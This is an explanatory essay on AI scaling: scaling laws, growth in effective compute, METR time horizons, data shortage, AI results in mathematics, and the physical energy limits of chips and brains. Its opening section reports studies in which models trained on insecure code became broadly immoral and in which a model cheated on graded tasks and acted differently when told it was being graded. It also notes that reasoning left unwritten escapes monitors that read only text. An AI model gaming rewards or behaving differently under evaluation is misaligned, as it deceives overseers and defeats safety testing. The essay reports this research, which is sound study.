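Critics of scaling without understanding complain that nobody can say where the gains will stop or what kind of system will result. Better knowledge of mechanisms might not do much to show where the gains will stop. Knowing how a model adds 36 and 59 doesn't tell anyone whether a model ten times larger could design a drug. A theory of scale that set a ceiling, as Carnot's theory did for the efficiency of heat engines, would help, but AI doesn't have one.

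The second complaint has better evidence. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, another 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, compares two experiments in which researchers deliberately gave a model bad training. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. It became immoral in general, recommending theft as a way to make money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless it was told in the prompt that it would be graded. The researchers could not have used any existing theory to predict that the bad behaviour would spread almost everywhere in the first case but stay within a recognisable type of situation in the second.

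Good behaviour is just as hard to predict. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Yet Anthropic had reported in May 2026 that such training sometimes generalized very well. Training on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved a model's behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the stories, while demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often not enough. Anthropic's impression is that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than giving examples alone. This finding is useful, but researchers reached it by trying several kinds of training and comparing the results.

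In response, Lindsey's team has shifted from aiming mainly at a full account of how models work to prioritizing research that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only its text may miss more.

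A defender of scaling can answer that developers don't have to predict a model's behaviour if they can test it before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that no one can test a model in every situation it might encounter, but it offers some support for testing. In one study, models that did better in an evaluation also tended to do better in real use. The evaluation was less reliable for predicting how often they would misbehave. Models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Testing can thus show which of two models is safer, but only after developers have built both.

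## How much capability more computing power buys

Before training a model, developers can forecast its loss, the error that training reduces, more accurately than anything else about it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. Researchers average this loss over a large sample of text that the model has not seen.

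### What scaling laws predict

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the basic form of a scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C.
- L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches.
- A and α are positive constants, which researchers fit to the results of earlier training runs. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves of this kind, without a floor, to language models of many sizes. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). Even if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an increase that large would take more than eight years.

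Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their formula, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) restates, separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D. With the constants that Hoffmann's group fitted, it is

L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28.

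The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. DeepMind tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. Chinchilla did better. The last row applies the formula to a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute and √10 (about 3.2) times its parameters and training tokens.

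| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

The floor of 1.69 limits how much additional compute can reduce the loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can guess every next word. Under this formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because half of that is well below the floor. Ten times the compute removes 29% of the part above the floor, which is only about 4% of the total loss. Kaplan's exponent implies a reduction of 11%. Curves that fit the same past results can give quite different forecasts for models much larger than those already trained.

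Nobody has fully explained why loss follows a power law. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular suggestion is that the data already contain power laws. In ordinary text, for example, the hundredth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the tenth most common. If a model learns common patterns first, each further pattern is rarer and improves its average prediction by less. That would explain the diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how far the curve will continue.

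### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The 4% cut in loss from ten times the compute can bring a large gain in capability, because most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, and a few hard ones can determine whether an answer is useful. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a difficult problem. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and a larger model gives it 90%. They predict the other 999 tokens equally well. The loss on the answer falls from 4.6 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, about a quarter of 1% of Chinchilla's loss, yet the larger model gets the problem right 90 times as often.

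Long tasks also magnify small gains in accuracy. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of its attempts. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Someone who only records whether the model finished may think a new ability appeared suddenly, even though the accuracy of each step rose smoothly. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses that attribute at least some apparent jumps to how researchers scored the test.

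Ability can also rise while the loss hardly changes. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. The loss then fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it used a small sample of text.

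Yudkowsky said of the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of a model ten times larger fairly well and still have little idea what that model will be able to do.

### How fast effective compute grows

Algorithms also improve, so effective compute grows faster than compute itself. The yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a little over elevenfold before rounding, is the product of three factors that are not equally certain:

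- **Better hardware (1.5).** Compute per dollar has grown at about this rate for six decades, which makes it the least uncertain of the three.
- **Higher spending (2.5).** Investment in computing hardware has grown at about this rate for a decade. Multiplied by the hardware factor it gives 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs over the same period. It also depends on investors, who could stop.
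- **Better algorithms (3).** The compute needed to match AlexNet, a network that made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. Researchers get similar results for language models, but over a shorter period. A newer estimate for modern systems is about sixfold.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the true figure could be much larger or smaller. Small differences in the factors become enormous when they compound:

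| Case | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors as above | 11-fold | 32 billion-fold |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year instead | 22.5-fold | 33 trillion-fold |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 3.4 million-fold |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75-fold | 550,000-fold |

The highest and lowest of these cases differ by a factor of 60 million after ten years, so a forecast that far ahead deserves little weight. The estimate is more useful over a few years. Genewein and colleagues think that growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. With Kaplan's exponent, that would cut the loss by 29%.

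### Compute spent on each problem

A finished model can do better by spending more test-time compute, and the simplest way is to try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one attempt succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ after n attempts.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. More attempts won't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, though in mathematics a computer can do this if the proof is in a language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step.

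When no such checker is available, a model can answer many times and return its most common answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model solved 71% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition with one attempt each, and 86.7% when it returned the most common of 64 answers. So using 64 times the test-time compute removed slightly more than half of the errors.

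By 2026, the same kind of spending was solving research problems. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, mostly from a single prompt to a single model, after trying about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total per result is about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's time.

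Companies rarely publish the cost of failures. OpenAI said the tokens for ten earlier solutions cost roughly $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) takes this to mean less than $2,000 per problem, and notes that OpenAI did not mention how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of compute on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

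Extra spending brings diminishing returns, and METR has compared how quickly returns fall for AI models and people in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while people would have gained about 4% for the same money. The models gained more speed per dollar than people only on budgets of $3,300 or less. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models.

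Users pay for test-time compute each time they use it, and the people with the best access to AI evidently think it is worth a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and that the top tenth used at least $23,000.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

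*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 and 6.5 months over the whole record.

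These estimates are imprecise because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Effective compute also grows roughly tenfold a year, which is consistent with ability rising in proportion to it, but the same trend fits other conclusions if we count a different input. Suppose the horizon grows in proportion to Cᵏ, where C is compute. If k is 1, ten times the compute brings a horizon ten times longer.

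| Input counted | Growth per year | k for a tenfold yearly rise in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 5-fold | 1.43 |
| Effective compute, with algorithms improving threefold | 11-fold | 0.95 |
| Effective compute, with algorithms improving sixfold | 22.5-fold | 0.74 |

The returns could therefore be faster than proportional, almost exactly proportional or slower. All three figures also assume that nothing else contributed, but in the same months developers gave models longer to reason and trained them on more programming tasks. METR is also confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which is another reason not to attribute the trend to compute. To isolate the effect of compute, a developer would have to train models of several sizes by the same recipe, give them equal test-time compute and compare their horizons.

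Horizons are much shorter on real work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50% horizon at roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do, because tasks that a computer can mark are tidier than real ones, and that the gap between the two is growing.

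Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. In March, its agents completed 23% of tasks that took two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that took four to eight hours. Since they succeeded more often on tasks twice as long, their horizon more than doubled in seven months. On METR's current trend, it would have nearly quadrupled, and OpenAI's two sets of figures are too coarse to rule that out.

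Progress may also be slower where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

### The shortage of training data

More compute brings smaller gains when the text to train on runs out. In the formula from Hoffmann's group, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.69 + 0.163 ≈ 1.85, barely better than the 1.86 achievable with ten times Chinchilla's compute and more data. To keep parameters and data in balance while compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 (√5) times as much text each year, and people don't write that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate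 that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade.

Reusing training text helps for a while. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* describes a 2023 correction to the formula that counts each repetition for less than the one before. In the correction's original fit, training on a text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no amount of repetition is worth more than about 16 times as much.

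Models can also write training data, though a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and may get worse. It does better if it spends test-time compute on each problem and keeps only the answers that pass a check. These answers are better than what it normally produces, so training on them improves the model, which can then attempt harder problems. AlphaZero mastered chess in much the same way, by learning from its own games.

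This method turns compute into data wherever a computer can check the result, as in mathematics, programming and games. Developers already rely on it heavily. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks of this kind, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. They think the data shortage may slow progress without stopping it. The shortage should matter most in fields such as medicine, where checking an answer can require a long experiment.

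### Whether AI can form new concepts

Generated data might not help enough if models can only rearrange ideas that people have already had. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that people formed concepts such as force by observing and acting on the world, while models get those concepts from text and cannot discover others. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

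Mathematics can test part of the hypothesis, because it needs no laboratory. The mathematician Lauren Williams said in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (February 2026) that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" or at problems far from any already solved. She was helping to organise First Proof, which tests AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept private. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems in the second round, later that year.

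Far more impressive results soon followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

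Only a minority of the year's AI results in mathematics were counterexamples, which a sceptic might dismiss because finding one can be a matter of searching through more cases than a person could. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's similar view that AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed, "tells us essentially nothing." Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues likewise count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

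It is harder to tell whether the proofs contain new concepts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two very different problems, and Sauer calls both solutions "deeply creative". The model recombined human ideas, but it used the technique in ways that an expert in it had not thought of.

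The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. The results of 2026 therefore refute the claim that AI can solve only problems close to those already solved. They don't show whether AI could form concepts from raw observation, because all these proofs start from definitions that people wrote.

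AI has done worse at inventing methods for AI research. According to The Decoder, the maintainer of the NanoGPT contest thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. The maintainer praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 as clever. The models started from a recipe that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were probably gone.

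Either a barrier to new concepts or the difficulty of checking new methods could explain these weak results. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly and with certainty, but the gain from a new training method can be hard to distinguish from chance. The apparent gains of two of the six models METR tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be random noise. The comparison with mathematics is also uneven because the strongest proofs came from internal models newer than those six.

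Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which The Free Press Journal described in October 2026. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists already had special relativity by 1911, and mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, so the system would need a much smaller leap than one trained without Newton's work. If it succeeded, the idea of an abstraction barrier would be hard to defend, because the system would have derived one of the deepest new concepts in physics from text alone.

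A failure would be less informative than a success, because not much text survives from before 1911. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a collection of, for example, 100 billion tokens would suit a model with only 5 billion parameters, far fewer than Chinchilla has. Such a model might fail because it had too little data. Generating more data with a modern model would not solve this, because the modern model's training text includes the answer, which could appear in the data it generates.

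### Logarithmic, proportional or faster

Effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability (logarithmic returns), progress would be linear. If each tenfold increase multiplies ability by ten (proportional returns), progress would be exponential. Recursive self-improvement could make progress faster still, because the growth rate would rise as AI improved.

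How much capability more computing power adds depends partly on the unit used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, the way every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. If a model's time horizon goes from 1 hour to 10 and then to 100, it grows exponentially in hours but linearly in orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown that either unit is the right one for measuring ability.

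Returns to computing power diminish sharply when measured by loss, the measure researchers understand best, and Dettmers's rule that linear progress needs exponential resources is about right. Returns diminish just as sharply on some kinds of problem. The known exact methods for NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each extra item doubles the work, ten times the compute lets a method handle only three or four more items.

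Time horizons are the best evidence for nearly proportional returns, but only to effective compute, which includes better algorithms. There is little evidence that raw compute alone produces returns that high. The evidence for faster-than-proportional returns is mainly METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and a single doubling could be a one-time gain.

The value of an ability may not rise in proportion to its score. OpenAI's model got results on only about 9% of the problems it tried in October, but that was enough to make many mathematicians reconsider the future of their profession. A model that scored zero on the same problems would have been worth nothing to them.

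## The minimum energy of a computation and how far chips are from it

Every FLOP uses energy, so the amount of compute a power station can support depends on how efficient the chips are. Physics sets a minimum energy for one part of computing, erasing information. Today's best AI chips use about two million times that minimum. Engineers can't close most of this gap with the current kind of transistor, but a computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use less energy than that minimum.

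### The Landauer limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has entropy k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it was before, leaves one possible state, and the entropy falls to k ln 1 = 0.
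3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

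Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. Random inputs carry two bits of information, but the output carries only 0.81 bits. A gate that discards its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits per operation and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules on average.

Cooling the chip lowers the limit but doesn't save energy. The limit at 3 kelvin is a hundred times smaller than at 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature, but a refrigerator then has to move the heat from the chip to the room. Even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back up to the 300-kelvin limit.

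The limit also resolves an old puzzle about the second law. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches the molecules in a gas and opens a tiny door to let the fast ones collect on one side. The temperature difference could then drive an engine, though the demon apparently did no work to create it. But the demon has to record what it sees, and clearing its memory releases at least enough heat to cancel the gain. If it could erase bits without releasing heat, such an engine would be possible.

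### Tests with beads, magnets and atoms

Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first direct test in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) give a full account in *Information and thermodynamics*. Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second held the bead in one of two traps. The left trap stood for 0 and the right trap for 1. They erased the bit as follows:

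1. With the laser at high power, the barrier between the traps was more than 8 kT. The bead would cross it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds, so the memory was stable.
2. They dimmed the laser over one second, which lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT. The bead could now cross about every 10 seconds.
3. They moved the container so that the water pushed the bead to the left with steadily growing force. The bead ended up on the left wherever it had started.
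4. They stopped the flow and raised the barrier again.

They calculated the heat from the force on the bead and the distance it moved, and averaged over a few hundred runs. A slow erasure released less heat than a fast one. For a push lasting τ seconds, the results fitted

heat = (0.69 + 8.15/τ) × kT,

which gives 2.3 kT for a push of 5 seconds and 1.0 kT for one of 30 seconds. When they let the data determine the first number too, they got 0.72, against a theoretical ln 2 of 0.693. Some individual runs released less heat than the limit, and a few even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules did part of the work. The limit applies only to the average.

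The bead didn't always end up on the left, and an erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum energy. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a more controlled version, in which a feedback system tracks a particle and pushes it as real traps would. Other groups have used different kinds of memory. *Logical and thermodynamical reversibility* (2023) lists tests on nanomagnets and on a tiny mechanical oscillator, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews others, including one with two traps of unequal shape. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a quantum test on a single atom.

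*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that these experiments leave out the energy needed to control the traps, which it estimates at several kT or more. In practice, Bérut's laser ran at 15 milliwatts or more, so it used at least 0.15 joules in a ten-second push, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the Landauer limit. The experiments are good evidence that the heat from the bit itself approaches kT ln 2, but nobody has built a complete memory device that works anywhere near that limit.

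### Speed and reliability

The term 8.15/τ in Bérut's fit is the heat above the limit when a bit is erased in time τ. Halving the time doubles this extra heat, and only an infinitely slow erasure would reach the limit. The number 8.15 is specific to a bead moving through water. Electrons in a transistor meet far less resistance, so a chip can switch in a fraction of a nanosecond without a billion-fold increase in heat.

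Reliability takes energy because a large enough thermal fluctuation flips a bit. The chance that a fluctuation carries a bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For Bérut's bead, raising the barrier from 2.2 kT to just over 8 kT made accidental crossings about 300 times rarer.

Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor has one chance to flip by accident in every cycle, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ chances a month. Limiting errors to one a month requires an energy barrier of about 61 kT, or nearly 90 times the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise allows a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability.

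A chip doesn't have to lose the energy that holds a bit in place. Today's transistors lose it as heat because they discharge abruptly. A circuit that recovered this energy could hold bits in place with high energy barriers and still release little heat.

### The gap for a current chip

Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts its power at 2,300 watts, so the chip performs

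35 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2,300 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

Nvidia's figures for a whole 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips give 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The company also advertises a higher speed of 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which a chip can reach only if it can skip many of the multiplications. That would raise the chip's efficiency to about 2.2 × 10¹³ operations per joule. At the lower speed, the chip uses 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 23 million times the energy needed to erase one bit.

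An operation erases more than one bit, though, and the gap depends on how many. If a chip multiplies two 4-bit numbers (8 bits in total), keeps a 4-bit answer and discards the inputs, it erases at least 4 bits. Real circuits erase more because they also discard intermediate results. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very lean 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch in each operation, and that a practical design might need 3,000 switches.

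| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy (joules) | Gap for Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 23 million |
| 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.3 million |
| 30 (lean multiplier) | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 760,000 |
| 3,000 (practical design) | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7,600 |

Ten is a reasonable assumption for a circuit that wastes little, which gives a gap of a little over six orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also puts the distance to the Landauer limit at about six orders of magnitude. The bottom row is calculated as if every switch in a practical design were necessary, but a better design might avoid many of them, so the row doesn't show that chips are closer to the physical limit than they seem.

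### The floor for present transistors

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient chips could become without a change of technology. Nearly all processors use a kind of circuit called CMOS, which represents bits by electric charge and throws the charge away when a bit changes. They estimated the least energy for the two things that use most of the power:

- **Switching transistors.** Each switch takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and each operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches.
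- **Charging wires.** Each wire takes C × V², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. They assume at least one wire per switch.

With mid-range values, an operation needs about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and about the same for the wires. This estimate leaves out current leaking through switched-off transistors because the leakage was negligible in nearly every case. It also includes only the short wires near the arithmetic circuits, so fetching data from memory would add to the total.

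Voltage has the most influence on the energy used by the wires, since halving it cuts that energy to a quarter. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its on current would then be only about four times its off current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use as much energy as the lower voltage saved. Ho and colleagues took 0.1 volts as the lowest practical value.

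They sampled all these quantities at random from their ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They converted this to 16-bit arithmetic by assuming that a multiplication with four times as many bits takes 16 times the energy. The result is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the real figure could easily be 40 or 1,000 times.

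Nobody seems to have redone the calculation for newer chips, but their specifications allow a rough update. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin performs about 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, which is about 170 times below the ceiling. Its predecessor, the B200, was slightly closer, at about 130 times below. In 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin is about 310 times below the ceiling. The 4-bit gap is bigger because Rubin is less than nine times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, while the assumed rule would make it 16 times as fast. Four years of new chips have therefore closed very little of the gap that Ho and colleagues found.

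Nvidia's figures partly support Dettmers, since they show Rubin's efficiency gain over the B200 coming entirely from shorter number formats, the kind of one-time gain he described. But he was wrong to treat the end of that gain as a physical limit, because even ordinary transistors could still become two orders of magnitude more efficient. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years from the H100's launch in 2022.

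Electricity isn't yet the main cost of computing. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became ten times cheaper to buy but no more efficient, the two costs would be equal, and cheaper manufacturing could then at most halve the total.

### The brain on 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence doesn't need megawatts. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, point out that the brain learns over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use. In 20 years, the brain uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Even at the H100's peak 16-bit efficiency, Grok 4's training run would have taken about 28,000 times as much energy. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a company can train a model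 once and then copy it.

Comparing operations per joule is much harder, because nobody agrees on what counts as an operation in a brain. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. (*Energetics of the brain and AI* gives 1.6 × 10²², but it uses a value for the Landauer limit that is less than half the correct one.) The table compares three estimates of how many operations a second the brain performs with that power. The lowest multiplies 100 trillion synapses by an average of one signal every two seconds, and counts each signal as one to ten operations.

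| Estimate | Operations per second | Efficiency compared with Rubin | Erasures available per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting signals at synapses | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.2 to 1.6 times | 13 million to 130 million |
| NIST | 10¹⁸ | 3,300 times | 6,700 |
| Dettmers (2015) | 10²¹ | 3.3 million times | 7 |

Depending on the estimate, the brain is either no more efficient than a current chip or millions of times better. The last column gives a reason to doubt Dettmers's figure. If it were right, the brain's energy per operation would be within a factor of seven of the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, even though a single bit needs dozens of times the limit to be reliable.

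Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of what physics allows for a machine of its size. His argument has two main parts:

1. **Synapses.** Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier with a precision of about 8 bits. To get that precision despite thermal noise, it has to move about 100,000 charged particles, at about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules each. For all the brain's synapses together, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
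2. **Wiring.** He pictures a nerve fibre or a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on to the next and pays a Landauer-sized cost for doing so. The brain's wiring would then need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

The total is about a tenth of the brain's actual power, which Cannell takes to be 10 watts. By the same reasoning, he estimates that GPUs are one to two orders of magnitude from their limit. If he is right, a machine that matches the brain will already have used up most of the possible gains from conventional hardware, leaving little room for a rapid jump beyond the brain.

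The argument about wiring fared badly in a public contest to check it, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the best objections. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles, each copying a bit from its neighbour. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, it rises along the whole wire at once, so no bits are copied or erased and the Landauer limit doesn't apply.

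A commenter called spxtr gave a counterexample that anyone can check. A certain 100-metre coaxial cable, fed with 1 watt at 5 gigahertz, delivers 0.094 watts at the far end and loses 0.906 watts as heat. Given the thermal noise, it could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. The heat per bit for each millimetre of cable is

0.906 ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules,

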